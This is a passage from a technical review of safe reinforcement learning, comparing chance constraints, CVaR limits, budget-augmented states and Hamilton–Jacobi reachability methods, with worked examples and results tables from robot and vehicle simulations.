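where V(s′) is J(s′) if s′ is safe and λ + W(s′) if it is not. If the resulting policy fails too often, the designer raises λ and solves again. The extra variable only doubles the number of states, whereas storing the whole history would make the problem far too large.

### Failing on purpose

The same equation shows a flaw in the requirement. After a violation, safety no longer affects the choice of action, so W can be much lower than J. If λ + W(s′) is less than J(s′), the optimal policy deliberately enters the unsafe state.

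Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, illustrate the problem with a one-step example. The controller has two actions. Action 0 has no cost and always fails, while action 1 has a cost of 1 and, because of noise, succeeds half the time. The designer requires a success probability of at least 25%. Always taking action 1 gives 50% success at an average cost of 1. Choosing between the actions by a fair coin toss gives 25% success at an average cost of 0.5, and this is the only optimal policy under the standard joint chance constraint. The policy adds certain failures to those caused by noise until the success probability falls to the required minimum. Successful runs don't benefit, since each still has a cost of 1.

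Their remedy leaves the operating cost of failed runs out of the objective. The optimiser chooses a weight between 0 and 1 for each run, together with the policy. This weight multiplies both the run's cost and its contribution to the success probability. Failed runs get weight 0 because they can only add cost. In the one-step example, the controller can now always take action 1 and give each successful run a weight of ½. The weighted success probability is 0.5 × ½ = 0.25, and the weighted cost is also 0.25. The coin-tossing policy has the same two values when its successful runs get full weight.

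The new objective therefore gives deliberate failure the same value as an honest attempt. To break these ties, Schmid and colleagues add a second optimisation that picks the safest of the optimal policies. They found no measurable ties in problems with more than a few steps.

The effect appears in simulations of a delivery robot that must reach a target with probability 0.6 while using little energy. Under the standard constraint, the robot sometimes gives up near the start and otherwise takes a long, safe route. Its successful runs used an average of 21.8 units of energy over 1,000 simulations. Under the new objective, they used 19.7 units because the robot takes shorter, riskier routes and fails only when one of them goes wrong.

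Schmid and colleagues repeated the comparison in four other layouts, again with a required success probability of 0.6. A run fails if the robot enters an obstacle or does not reach the target within 15 steps. The table gives average costs for policies from dynamic programming.

| Layout | Standard: all runs | Standard: failed | Standard: successful | New: all runs | New: failed | New: successful |
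|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 9.84 | 0.96 | 16.38 | 12.53 | 6.85 | 16.23 |
| Simple-Slit | 9.46 | 0.68 | 16.23 | 11.39 | 6.75 | 14.31 |
| Zigzag | 8.47 | 0.72 | 13.30 | 10.16 | 6.83 | 12.63 |
| Balls | 5.85 | 0.73 | 9.21 | 5.93 | 4.10 | 7.04 |

A failed run has a cost below 1 under the standard constraint, because the robot barely moves, and between 4 and 7 under the new objective, because the robot fails on the way. The reduction in cost on successful runs ranges from 1% in the simple layout to 24% in the one with scattered round obstacles.

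In the slit layout, where a risky gap offers a shortcut, the standard constraint gave the designer no useful trade-off, because raising the required success probability only reduced the number of runs in which the robot stayed at home and left the cost of successful runs unchanged. With the new objective, successful runs had a cost of 12.4 when the robot used the gap and succeeded 46% of the time, and 17.0 when it went around and succeeded 96% of the time.

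A fixed penalty for failure would not have solved this. In the slit layout, a successful run has a total cost about 15.6 higher than a failed one under the standard constraint. With any smaller penalty, giving up still has the lower total cost, and the robot fails as often as the constraint allows. A larger penalty makes it attempt every delivery, so the success rate rises well above the 60% the designer asked for.

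Averaged over all runs, the reformulation had a higher total cost in every layout, by 27% in the simple one. That is acceptable if the cost of a failed run is irrelevant, as with the fuel used by an aircraft that crashes. It is a poor choice if violations are mild and reversible. For example, when a building reaches 26 °C instead of 23 °C for an afternoon, its owner still pays for that afternoon's electricity and may be happy to accept less comfort for a lower bill.

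The optimiser also gives weight 0 to successful runs above a certain cost. Without this rule, a controller could lower its score by making a high-cost successful run fail. But with the rule, the objective does not depend on how high the cost of those runs becomes.

The method also takes more computation. The optimiser has to track a run's accumulated cost, so the state needs a second extra variable, which is continuous. On the robot's 50 × 50 grid, this raised the number of states from 2,500 to 562,500, and solving for one value of λ took 80 to 110 seconds. Schmid and colleagues bound the loss of safety caused by the grid. The bound shrinks as the cells get smaller, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Reinforcement learning avoids the grid, but it took at least 91 minutes, and in three of the four layouts its successful runs had higher costs than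 those from dynamic programming. In the slit layout, it never found the shortcut.

### The mean of the worst runs

A limit on violation probability counts all failed runs equally. The grazing policy of the previous section was unsafe for one step in every run, and the crashing policy for 100 steps in 1% of runs. Only the crashing policy meets a 5% limit. But for a motor that tolerates a moment of overheating and burns out after 100 steps of it, the grazing policy is safer because it never burns out the motor.

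Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes the size of the harm into account. At level β, it is the mean cost over the worst fraction β of outcomes. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, use its standard formula,

CVaR_β(Z) = min over t of { t + E[max(Z − t, 0)] / β },

where Z is the cost. The best t is the threshold that separates the worst fraction β from the rest.

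For the crashing policy and β = 5%, the worst 5% of runs are the 1% that cost 100 and another 4% that cost nothing, so their mean cost is 20. The formula gives the same value at t = 0, where it equals 0 + 1/0.05 = 20. A larger t gives a higher value, for instance 50 + 0.5/0.05 = 60 at t = 50. The grazing policy has a CVaR of 1 at every level, so it satisfies a CVaR limit of 5 while the crashing policy violates it, although both have an expected cost of 1. At β = 100%, CVaR is the ordinary expected cost, and as β approaches zero it approaches the worst-case cost.

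If even one unsafe step is too many, limiting the CVaR adds nothing to limiting the expected number of unsafe steps. The CVaR of the number of unsafe steps at level 5% can be below 1 only if fewer than 5% of runs contain a violation. All violations then fall in the worst 5% of runs, so the CVaR is the expected number of unsafe steps divided by 0.05. Keeping the CVaR below 1 is therefore the same as keeping the expected number below 0.05, the budget derived from the violation probability in the previous section.

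Limiting the CVaR of a whole run's cost makes the effect of one more unsafe step depend on how many came before, because the term max(Z − t, 0) depends on the total cost. Lee and colleagues avoid this by limiting the CVaR of the cost at a single step drawn at random from a run, with later steps less likely to be drawn because of discounting. For a fixed t, the objective is a discounted sum with a modified reward, which any standard algorithm can optimise. They train the policy with PPO, adjust t and the multiplier λ slightly, and repeat. Their theory also covers other optimized certainty equivalents, which replace max(·, 0)/β with other functions.

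The shortcut changes what the limit means. If runs have 1,000 steps and all steps count equally, 0.1% of steps are unsafe under both the grazing policy and the crashing policy, and the per-step CVaR at 5% is 0.02 for both. The per-step CVaR therefore does not distinguish harm spread thinly over all runs from harm concentrated in a few, although making that distinction is the main reason to use CVaR.

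Lee and colleagues tested the method on Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks that are deterministic by default. To create risk, they added Gaussian noise to every action in training and evaluation. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, which they describe as 5% of the action range. The table gives averages over the last ten evaluation runs for a simple point robot.

| Task | Cost, unconstrained PPO | Cost, CVaR method | Reward, unconstrained PPO | Reward, CVaR method |
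|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Goal | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

Achieving zero cost reduced the reward by 89% on Button and by a little over a third on Circle and Goal. On Push, the constrained robot received more reward, perhaps because avoiding hazards also led it to a better way of doing the task.

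These results are weak evidence for CVaR in particular. The cost at each step was 0 or 1, and the limit was 0. A nonnegative cost has a CVaR of zero only if it is always zero, and the same is true of its mean, so limiting the mean cost to zero would have set the same requirement. The table includes no other constrained method for comparison. Ten runs without a violation are also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as 26%.

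CVaR matters more in the paper's velocity tasks, where walking and swimming robots must limit their speed, which varies continuously. In these tasks, t settled at the speed that the robot exceeded in a fraction β of steps, as expected from the formula. Training took 5 to 18 million steps, and the step sizes for t and λ needed tuning.

### Carrying the remaining budget in the state

A stricter option is to require every run to stay within its budget. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) does this by adding the remaining budget z to the state. At the start, z equals the full budget d. After a step with cost c, it becomes z − c, or (z − c)/γ if costs are discounted. The policy receives its normal reward while z is non-negative and a large penalty at every step once z is negative. The aim is to keep z non-negative almost surely.

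An ordinary learning algorithm can train on the modified problem without a multiplier. Because the policy observes z, it can take more risks when 20 unsafe steps remain and act carefully when none do. A policy under an expected-cost budget usually observes only the physical state, so it behaves the same way in both situations.

Discounting again gives too little weight to late harm. Here, the reason is that dividing by γ makes the unused budget grow during safe steps. Using undiscounted costs can avoid this when runs have a fixed length.

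Unbounded noise can make it impossible to guarantee that a policy stays within a budget of unsafe steps. In the one-dimensional system with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.25, every step has a small chance of being unsafe even under action 0. All 1,000 steps could therefore be unsafe, so no policy can guarantee a budget below 1,000 with probability one. However, 6% of runs have any unsafe steps, about 0.2% have more than one, and about 0.004% have more than two. A designer could set the budget at two and accept the 0.004% risk of exceeding it. In a run without end, the number of unsafe steps would eventually exceed any finite budget.

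Almost-sure satisfaction of a safety constraint is a sensible goal when the noise is bounded and the controller can compensate for it. Otherwise, there may be no policy that satisfies the constraint. Because the penalty is finite, the algorithm still returns a policy, which balances reward against the chance of running out of budget. That balance depends on the size of the penalty, which the designer did not choose to represent an acceptable level of risk.

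### Certifying a probability limit from samples

Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, also include the remaining budget in the state, but they use it to compute a probability. They require the discounted total cost of a run to stay below a threshold d with probability at least 1 − δ. The policy sees the state s, the remaining budget b and the time step h, and q(s, b, h) is the probability that the budget runs out when the run continues from that point. This probability equals the average of q over the possible next states, each with its reduced budget, so a program can compute q backwards from the end of the run.

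To keep the table finite, Lu and Yi round the initial budget down and each cost up. They also end the run once the remaining discounted cost is negligible, and make an allowance for the part they leave out. Each approximation can only raise the computed risk above the true risk.

The transition probabilities are unknown, so the program draws n next states for every pair of state and action. From each sample it builds a set of transition probabilities compatible with that sample. At each step of the backward calculation, it uses the member of the set that gives the highest risk. If every set contains the true probabilities, then for any policy the result is an upper limit on its probability of violation. The same samples can therefore be used for all of the enormous number of possible policies, including one the program picks after looking at the data.

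The theorem says that, with high confidence, the returned policy meets the original chance constraint and earns nearly as much as the best policy that satisfies the rounded test with a margin ρ to spare. Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of samples needed for each state-action pair is

1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²),

where ε is the tolerated loss of reward. With γ = 0.99 and a margin of one percentage point, the second term alone is a million. Lu and Yi also prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. Halving the margin quadruples this term, so a designer who wants to run very close to the permitted risk pays for it in data.

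The guarantee covers only problems with finitely many states and actions, in which each action has a limited number of possible outcomes. The program must be able to sample any action in any state, which usually requires a simulator. The theorem also assumes a solver that finds the best certified policy, and Lu and Yi do not claim that such a solver runs in reasonable time.

They tested the method on a simulated power network with 14 nodes and one battery, using an index of line overload as the safety cost. The overload could exceed its threshold in at most 15% of runs. With 5,000 samples per state-action pair, all 60 trials chose the best permitted policy, which had a return of 4.464. A method that used an expected-cost budget strict enough to imply the same 15% limit returned no policy with up to 10,000 samples. Even with perfect knowledge of the network, that method's best return was 4.455.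 The chance constraint therefore needed far less data here but improved the return by only 0.2%.

For larger problems, Lu and Yi offer a second algorithm that adjusts a randomized policy using estimated gradients and then tests it on new runs. It accepts the policy only if the observed failure rate plus ρ/2 is within the limit, and otherwise reports the result as unresolved. With one constraint, a margin ρ of two percentage points and 95% confidence, the test takes about 18,000 runs. The test certifies safety but does not guarantee that the policy is close to the best one.

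### A probability limit without a time limit

Cordiano and colleagues extend the joint chance constraint to runs that never end. They add three variables to the state: the flag ξ, a variable that is 1 only at the moment of the first violation, and the current discount factor γ^t. The controller needs the discount factor because the operating cost is discounted and the violation probability is not, so a risk worth taking for a saving now may not be worth taking for the same saving 100 steps later.

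A limit on the probability of ever leaving a bounded safe region cannot be met under unbounded noise of constant strength. Cordiano and colleagues point out that it can be met if the noise fades as the system approaches its target. Suppose the expected squared distance from the target halves at every step, and a distance of 1 or more is a violation. By Markov's inequality, the chance of a violation at a given step is at most the expected squared distance at that step. If the system starts at distance 0.2, these chances add up to at most 0.04 + 0.02 + 0.01 + … = 0.08. The system therefore stays safe forever with probability at least 92%, even if a single disturbance can be arbitrarily large.

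The method raises or lowers the penalty λ for failure until the violation probability meets the limit. Cordiano and colleagues claim that this converges to a deterministic policy that is both optimal and within the limit. Their proof assumes that the violation probabilities of successive policies converge, but they do not in the one-step example of Schmid and colleagues. Below λ = 2 the best choice is action 0, which always fails, and above it the best choice is action 1, which fails half the time. The permitted failure rate is 75%, so λ hovers around 2 while the policy switches between the two actions. The optimal policy within the limit picks each action with probability one half. The claim seems to need an extra condition that excludes ties between actions like the one at λ = 2.

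In continuous problems a neural network has to approximate J, and the theorem does not cover the approximation error, which can push the failure rate well above the limit. Cordiano and colleagues simulated a vehicle steering around a rectangular obstacle, which it was allowed to hit in at most 10% of runs, under noise cut off at ±0.3 in each direction. From one starting point, it hit the obstacle in 4.5% of 200 runs. They then tried 185 starting points with 500 runs each. The failure rate was within the limit for 168 of them, between 10% and 20% for 11, and between 20% and 71% for the remaining 6.

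They also compared the method with model predictive control, which plans a few steps ahead at every moment. Here, the controller had to avoid the obstacle in 25 sampled futures. It hit the obstacle in 17% of runs and had an average operating cost of 672, against 528 for the learned policy. It took an average of 2.94 seconds per decision, compared with 0.01 for the learned policy.

Part of the difference in cost comes from failed runs. After a collision, the learned policy no longer accounts for the obstacle and takes the lowest-cost path to the target, as the equation for W prescribes. On a real vehicle, the designer would have to replace this behaviour with an emergency stop or a return to safety.

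### Matching the requirement to the harm

A joint chance constraint suits harm that is complete at the first violation, such as a collision or a chemical spill. The designer has to specify both the horizon and the probability, and should examine how runs fail. If failed runs have a much lower operating cost than successful runs, the policy may have learned to fail because doing so lowers that cost, and excluding failed runs from the operating cost is a reasonable response.

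CVaR over the whole run is the better choice when harm grows with the size or duration of the violation and the rare large cases matter most, as with overheating or flooding. The designer must consider the amount of data when choosing β, since the worst 5% of 100 runs is only five runs. The per-step version is better when each moment matters on its own, as when limiting a machine's speed near people.

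Some systems absorb harm up to a threshold and fail beyond it. A power line can carry a certain amount of overload before it needs repair, and a patient can tolerate a certain total dose of a drug. A chance constraint fits these cases because it limits the probability that the total harm exceeds the threshold. Including the remaining budget in the state lets the policy become more careful as the total approaches the threshold. If the disturbances have a known bound and the controller can always keep enough reserve, the designer can require the total to stay below the threshold in every run.

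An expected-cost budget is enough for harm that simply adds up, such as wear. Real machines usually cause several kinds of harm at once, and the designer can limit each one differently. A delivery vehicle might have a limit on the probability of a collision, a CVaR limit on how late its worst deliveries are, and an expected-cost budget for tyre wear. Each requirement adds a multiplier and possibly a state variable, so it makes sense to use the stricter forms only for the harms that need them.

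## Learning a worst-case reachability value

A reachability value indicates from the current state whether the policy will violate the safety requirement. It is the highest value that the constraint function h will reach along the future trajectory. Without noise, its sign shows exactly which states are feasible. Under noise, the usual way of learning it produces a number that is neither a worst case nor a probability. The main fix is to plan against the worst disturbance in a known range, which restores the guarantee but can greatly reduce reward.

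### The value without noise

As before, h is zero or less in allowed states and positive in a violation. With deterministic dynamics, a deterministic policy π has only one trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, … from each starting state, and its reachability value is

V^π(s₀) = max over t ≥ 0 of h(s_t).

The optimal value V(s) is the lowest value that any policy achieves from s. If V(s) ≤ 0, some policy keeps h at or below zero forever, so s belongs to the largest feasible set. If V(s) > 0, every policy leads to a violation.

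For the braking car from the first section, let h = −d, where d is the distance to the obstacle. The best policy brakes fully, and h is highest when the car comes to rest. The car needs v²/20 metres to stop, so V = v²/20 − d, which is the certificate F from that section. At 30 m/s and 40 metres from the obstacle, h is −40, but V is +5 because the car needs 5 metres more than it has.

A program can compute V without simulating whole trajectories. The highest level from now on is either the present level or the highest level from the next state on, so

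V(s) = max{ h(s), min over a of V(s′) },

where s′ is the state that follows s under action a. Control engineers call this approach Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, because in continuous time the equation becomes a partial differential equation of the Hamilton–Jacobi type. The classical method stores V at every point of a grid. With 100 points per state variable, a system with six variables needs a trillion grid points, and Ganai and colleagues report that six dimensions is about the limit of what engineers have handled this way in practice.

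### Discounting the safety equation

Reinforcement learning can replace the grid with a neural network that learns from observed transitions. But the equation above is a poor basis for learning because it can have many solutions. Suppose the car remains stationary 5 metres from the obstacle. The equation then becomes V = max{−5, V}. The correct value, −5, satisfies it, but so does every larger number. If the network's initial estimate is 10, updates based on this equation will leave it at 10.

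Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019) removed this problem in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* by adding a discount factor γ just below 1. Their discounted safety Bellman equation is

V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{ h(s), min over a of V(s′) }.

For the stationary car with γ = 0.99, one update changes the guess of 10 to 0.01 × (−5) + 0.99 × 10 = 9.85. Further updates bring it closer to −5, which is now the only solution. In general, each pass over all states multiplies the largest error by at most γ, a property called contraction.

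Discounting makes distant violations count for less. If h stays at −1 for n steps and is +1 from then on, the discounted value is −1 + 2γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, this is negative once n reaches 69, so a state that is certain to lead to a violation 69 steps later looks safe. Raising γ to 0.999 moves the cutoff to 693 steps but slows learning. Reducing an error to a hundredth of its size can then take about 4,600 passes instead of 460.

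Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, call this discounting ad hoc because it is added directly to the update rather than derived from a cost defined over the whole trajectory. In their alternative, a trajectory has a nonzero cost only while it is inside the target or unsafe set, and the value is the discounted sum of these costs. In theory, any visit to the set makes the sum nonzero, however late it comes. A neural network may still miss a late visit, because the visit's discounted cost can be smaller than the network's error. Their proofs also assume deterministic dynamics.

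### Combining the value with reward

A controller that only minimises V is safe but may never complete its task. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu and colleagues, 2022) combined the reachability value with reward maximisation. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) restates that paper's objective in two parts. From a feasible starting state, the policy must maximise expected reward while keeping V^π at or below zero. From an infeasible one, where a violation is unavoidable, it must minimise V^π.

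At 30 m/s with 60 metres to go, for example, V is −15, so the car can keep its speed for another 15 metres before it has to brake. With 40 metres to go, the car can't avoid a crash and can only brake as hard as possible to make it less severe.

This constraint is stricter than a budget on expected cost, and the designer doesn't have to choose a budget. It rules out the second section's grazing policy, which is unsafe for one step in every run. It also applies to each feasible state separately, so a Lagrangian method needs a multiplier for every state, which a neural network can supply. Ganai and colleagues list tests of the method with up to 112 state variables, including lidar readings. They classify the method as one for deterministic dynamics.

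### What random transitions break

Under noise, one policy can produce many trajectories from the same state, each with its own highest level of h. The designer might want to know the highest of these levels, or the fraction of trajectories on which h exceeds zero. A learner that fits V to sampled next states usually minimises the squared error between its prediction and a target computed from each sample. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the average of the targets, so the learner estimates neither of the quantities the designer might want.

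Suppose that h is −1 in a safe state, and that each step has a 1% chance of an absorbing violation, one from which the system never returns, where h is +1. With 50 steps to go, the violation probability is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5%. The worst case is +1. Without discounting, the averaged value is

0.605 × (−1) + 0.395 × (+1) = −0.21.

This is negative, so the learner classifies the state as safe although two runs in five end in a violation.

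The result also depends on how the designer scales h. If h is v for a violation and −1 for a safe state, the averaged value is positive only when the violation probability exceeds 1/(1 + v). The table compares three choices of v for the same system and 39.5% risk.

| Level of h in a violation | Averaged value with 50 steps to go | Violation probability at which the sign turns | Steps to go at which the sign turns |
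|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | −0.57 | 91% | 239 |
| +1 | −0.21 | 50% | 69 |
| +10 | +3.34 | 9% | 10 |

In a deterministic system, the size of h during a violation does not affect the sign of the undiscounted value. A designer can therefore measure h in any unit and cap its size during violations. Under noise, this cap can make a dangerous state look safe.

The discount factor can also change the sign of the averaged value. If the example with v = 1 runs forever, a violation is certain, but the averaged value is −0.005 with γ = 0.99 and +0.82 with γ = 0.999.

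Algorithms also differ in whether they average over next states before or after taking the maximum. Suppose h is −0.2 now, and the next state has a value of −1 or +0.4 with equal probability. Averaging first gives −0.3, so the maximum is −0.2, which looks safe. Taking the maximum for each sample first gives −0.2 and +0.4, whose average of +0.1 looks unsafe. Averaging first is always at least as optimistic, because the maximum of an expectation is never larger than the expectation of the maximum. Taking the maximum first can still underestimate the expected maximum of h over the run, because the value of the next state is itself an average.

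In the first section's example, the car's brakes are weaker on one stop in ten. At 20 m/s and 22 metres from the obstacle, its value is −2 on a dry road and +3 on a wet one, which averages to −1.5. The learner therefore classifies the state as safe, even though the car hits the obstacle one time in ten. If h had only two levels, chosen to match the tolerated risk, the average would measure a probability. The methods in the next section are based on this idea.

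### Replacing chance with an adversary

The worst-case repair treats the noise as an opponent. Let the next state be f(s, a, d), where the disturbance d can be anything in a bounded set D. The equation becomes

V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{ h(s), min over a of max over d in D of V(f(s, a, d)) }.

Without the discount, V(s) ≤ 0 means that some policy keeps the system safe against every sequence of disturbances from D. The guarantee uses no probabilities and does not require the disturbances to be independent, so it also covers a series of gusts that all push the same way.

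In this equation, the adversary sees the action before it chooses the disturbance. In the one-dimensional system, the next state is a + d and h = |s| − 1. If |d| can be as large as b, the worst next state under the best action, a = 0, has h = b − 1. The value at the centre is therefore −0.1 for b = 0.9 and +0.1 for b = 1.1, which agrees with the first section, where the system could stay safe forever only under the smaller noise. If the controller saw the disturbance first, it could always cancel it with a = −d, so every safe state would be feasible for any b. A real controller usually acts before it knows the disturbance, so a guarantee computed with the order reversed would not apply to it.

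For a large system, the program cannot try every disturbance at every state. ISAACS (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2023) uses a second neural network as the adversary. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Run the controller and the adversary together and record the states, actions, disturbances and values of h.
2. Fit a safety critic, a network that predicts the value from the state, action and disturbance, to the discounted equation.
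3. Change the controller to lower the predicted value and the adversary to raise it.

Using a learned adversary makes the computation manageable but weakens the guarantee. The critic learns the worst case only over the disturbances its adversary has found, so if the adversary is weak, the critic overestimates safety. Researchers can check for this by freezing the finished controller and training a new adversary against it.

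### How large a disturbance to plan for

If the noise is unbounded, the designer has to choose a cutoff. Noise that is independent across steps stays within the cutoff for 1,000 steps with 95% probability if the chance of exceeding it at each step is about 0.005%. For one-dimensional Gaussian noise, this means a cutoff of 4.05 standard deviations. A policy that is safe against every disturbance within this cutoff has at most a 5% chance of a violation over the run, so it satisfies a joint chance constraint.

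The table applies this to the one-dimensional system with noise of standard deviation 0.25. As in the second section, the reward equals the action. The last column gives the largest constant action that meets the same 5% limit when the designer calculates the risk from the full distribution.

| Steps | Cutoff in standard deviations | Cutoff b | Largest action, worst-case method | Largest action, full distribution |
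|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.80 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 3.47 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 4.05 | 1.01 | none | none |

The worst-case method loses 16% of the reward over 10 steps and 27% over 100. It guards equally against large disturbances in both directions, although only those towards the upper edge are likely to cause a violation. For 1,000 steps, the cutoff is just above 1, so the feasible set is empty. If the designer accepts a 10% risk, the cutoff falls to 0.97 and the whole interval becomes feasible.

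In other systems the feasible set shrinks gradually. With 30 metres of clear road, the car's highest safe speed is 24.5 m/s if its brakes always deliver 10 m/s². It falls to 21.9 m/s if the adversary can reduce the braking to 8 m/s², and to 17.3 m/s for a reduction to 5 m/s². If the adversary can disable the brakes, the car is unsafe whenever it is moving towards the obstacle.

The loss can be much larger when disturbances accumulate. Suppose a boat drifts with its engine off, and a random gust moves it at each step, with a standard deviation of 0.25 metres. A bound that holds for all 100 gusts with 95% probability is 0.87 metres per step, so the adversary can push the boat 87 metres in one direction over 100 steps. But random gusts partly cancel, and the boat has a 95% chance of staying within about 5.6 metres of its starting point. A designer who relies on the worst case would reserve about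 fifteen times as much room as necessary.

The choice of cutoff also depends on the noise model. For six independent Gaussian components, the 1,000-step cutoff rises only slightly, from 4.05 to 4.45 standard deviations per component. For a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common model for noise with occasional large shocks, it rises to about 20 standard deviations. If the designer assumes Gaussian noise but the real noise has such shocks, it will exceed the cutoff much more often than planned.

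### When training departs from the worst case

A paper can state the worst-case equation and still train on averages. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a car that must steer around an obstacle on a slippery road. From 15 m/s, a car on such a surface needs about 38 metres to stop, so steering may be the only way to avoid a crash. But steering too sharply can make the car spin. The constraint function therefore combines the distance to the obstacle with a measure of the car's stability, and the larger of the two dominates.

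Five professional drivers made more than 300 avoidance runs in a production car. Jiang and colleagues mirrored and shifted the recordings to obtain about 4.4 million transitions, with collisions in about 35% of the trajectories, and trained a reachability value on them. Their equation includes a maximum over a bounded set of disturbances, but the training target uses only the single next state in the log, so it averages over the disturbances for the reasons above. Approximating the maximum would require several outcomes of the same state and action, or a model that allows the disturbance to be chosen.

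The policy's safety requirement is even weaker. The cost at each step is zero when the learned value is at or below zero, and grows to at most 1 as the value rises. A PID Lagrangian method like those in the second section keeps the expected discounted cost below 1. The theory covers bounded disturbances, but the trained policy has no guarantee against them.

The learned value was still useful. In simulation, Jiang and colleagues compared their method with a version that replaced the learned value with the current level of h. Both avoided the obstacle in all ten runs, but the full method reached the target beyond it every time, while the other version did so in 70% of runs. They then tested the policy on a real car at about 15 m/s, with the electronic stability control off. Compared with a conventional planner and tracking controller, the policy reduced the peak sideways speed from 1.24 to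 0.67 m/s and the peak rate of turn from 32.1 to 15.5 degrees per second. This single comparison, on a surface with about the same grip as in training, shows that the policy can work on a real car but does not establish a failure rate.

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* includes both an adversary and random transitions in its theorem. The method learns a single value that combines reward and safety. Roughly, the value of an action is the smaller of its future reward and K times its future safety margin, where K is a constant. The safety margin has the opposite sign to h, so it is positive when the system is safe. An action with a future reward of 50 and a scaled margin of 100 has a value of 50. If the reward is 500 but the scaled margin is −20, the value is −20, so no reward can compensate for a predicted violation.

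K must be large enough that the margin never limits the reward of a safe policy. With γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1 per step and a smallest safety margin of 0.1, the paper's formula gives K = 1,010. The required K grows without bound as the smallest margin approaches zero. According to the paper, a large K can make training unstable, so in practice the designer has to tune it.

For finitely many states, actions and disturbances, the theorem guarantees that the policy almost surely stays in the feasible set, whatever the adversary does. But the theorem's safety margin is an average over random next states, so the proof assumes that this average is negative for every action that could leave the feasible set under some disturbance. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of permanent failure, with a margin of −1, and otherwise leads to a safe future with a margin of +1. Its average margin is 0.98,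 so the assumption fails. It would hold only if the margin for failure were below −99.

A designer can make the assumption more plausible by including all the noise in the disturbance d, so that each combination of state, action and disturbance has one outcome. The adversary can then select a bad outcome with certainty, so its margin is not averaged with those of the good outcomes. The theorem also assumes that learning starts close to a value function that separates safe actions from unsafe ones. It shows that learning preserves this separation, but not that learning finds it from an arbitrary start.

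The paper tested a neural-network version on eleven simulated tasks with an added adversary, using five training runs per task and 300 test runs for each. The table gives averages for four of the tasks. The safety filter is a shield that replaces the policy's action only near the boundary of the safe region.

| Task | Reward, joint value | Cost, joint value | Reward, safety filter | Cost, safety filter | Reward, PPO-Lagrangian | Cost, PPO-Lagrangian |
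|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 | 0.03 | 1,170 | 0 | 1,074 | 0.97 |
| Walker | 2,870 | 0 | 973 | 0 | 3,963 | 0.25 |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 1,783 | 0 | 986 | 0.01 | 2,214 | 152.87 |
| Walker, speed limit | 1,842 | 0.01 | 547 | 0.35 | 1,583 | 1.56 |

The joint value earned much more reward than the filter on all four tasks, with a cost at or near zero. PPO-Lagrangian earned more than the joint value on two of them but violated the constraints more often. These averages can hide a bad training run. The Hopper cost of 0.03 has a standard deviation of 0.08, as would happen if four of five training runs had no cost and one had a cost of about 0.17. If each failure costs 1, as the other Hopper results suggest, the policy from that one run would have failed in about one test run in six.

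### Errors in the learned value

Even without noise, a neural network only approximates V. Li and colleagues show that if the safety critic's error never exceeds ε, a designer can accept only states and actions with a predicted value of −ε or less, and all of them will be truly feasible. The difficulty is finding ε, which they do not claim to know how to do. They use a threshold of zero in their experiments.

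This margin cannot correct the error from averaging. In the 50-step example, the averaged value is −0.21 and the worst case is +1, so the margin would have to be 1.21. The resulting threshold of −1.21 would reject every state, since even a perfectly safe one has a value of −1.

Safe Score Matching, the method of Li and colleagues, assumes deterministic dynamics and uses a diffusion policy so that it can learn several distinct safe actions for the same state. For example, a drone may be able to pass an obstacle on the left or the right but not fly straight ahead. A Gaussian policy fitted to both routes will often produce an action between them and steer the drone into the obstacle. A diffusion policy can learn both routes because it starts from a random action and refines it in several steps. In states that the safety critic classifies as feasible, training guides the policy towards higher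 reward among the actions that the critic accepts. In states classified as infeasible, training guides the policy towards actions with a lower worst-case violation.

On a simulated running robot with a speed limit, Safe Score Matching had an average cost of 0.0 and a reward of 2,754 over five training runs. The algorithm from *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* had a cost of 392 and a reward of 5,014, because in two of its five runs the robot exceeded the limit at almost every step. Its constraint is strict in theory but did not prevent these failures, even though the task had no deliberate noise. On a swimming robot, Safe Score Matching had a cost of 0.5, but two other methods earned more reward, with costs of 6.5 and 14.5.

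Li and colleagues also measured how often the critic was wrong. They ran the policy from each starting state that a method predicted to be safe and counted the runs with a violation. On two of three flight tasks, Safe Score Matching had the smallest share of errors. On the third, where the drone repeatedly flew close to the limit, Safe Score Matching predicted the fewest states to be safe, and the algorithm from *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* was right more often. The same test works under noise if the designer runs the policy many times from each state, because a single safe run does not show that the state is safe.

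### When to plan for the worst

Worst-case design is most justified when physics or a specification limits the disturbance and a single failure would be catastrophic. A lift has a maximum load, a motor a maximum torque, and a sensor may have a specified tolerance. Designers can use these limits without knowing how often each value occurs. Such frequencies are hard to measure when the acceptable risk is tiny. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails in fewer than one run in a million takes about three million runs without a failure.

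Worst-case design also suits disturbances that have no stable probabilities. Another driver may react to what the car does, and wind in a new location may not follow the pattern in the training data. A guarantee that covers every disturbance in D still holds in these cases if the real disturbances stay in D and the controller can compensate for them.

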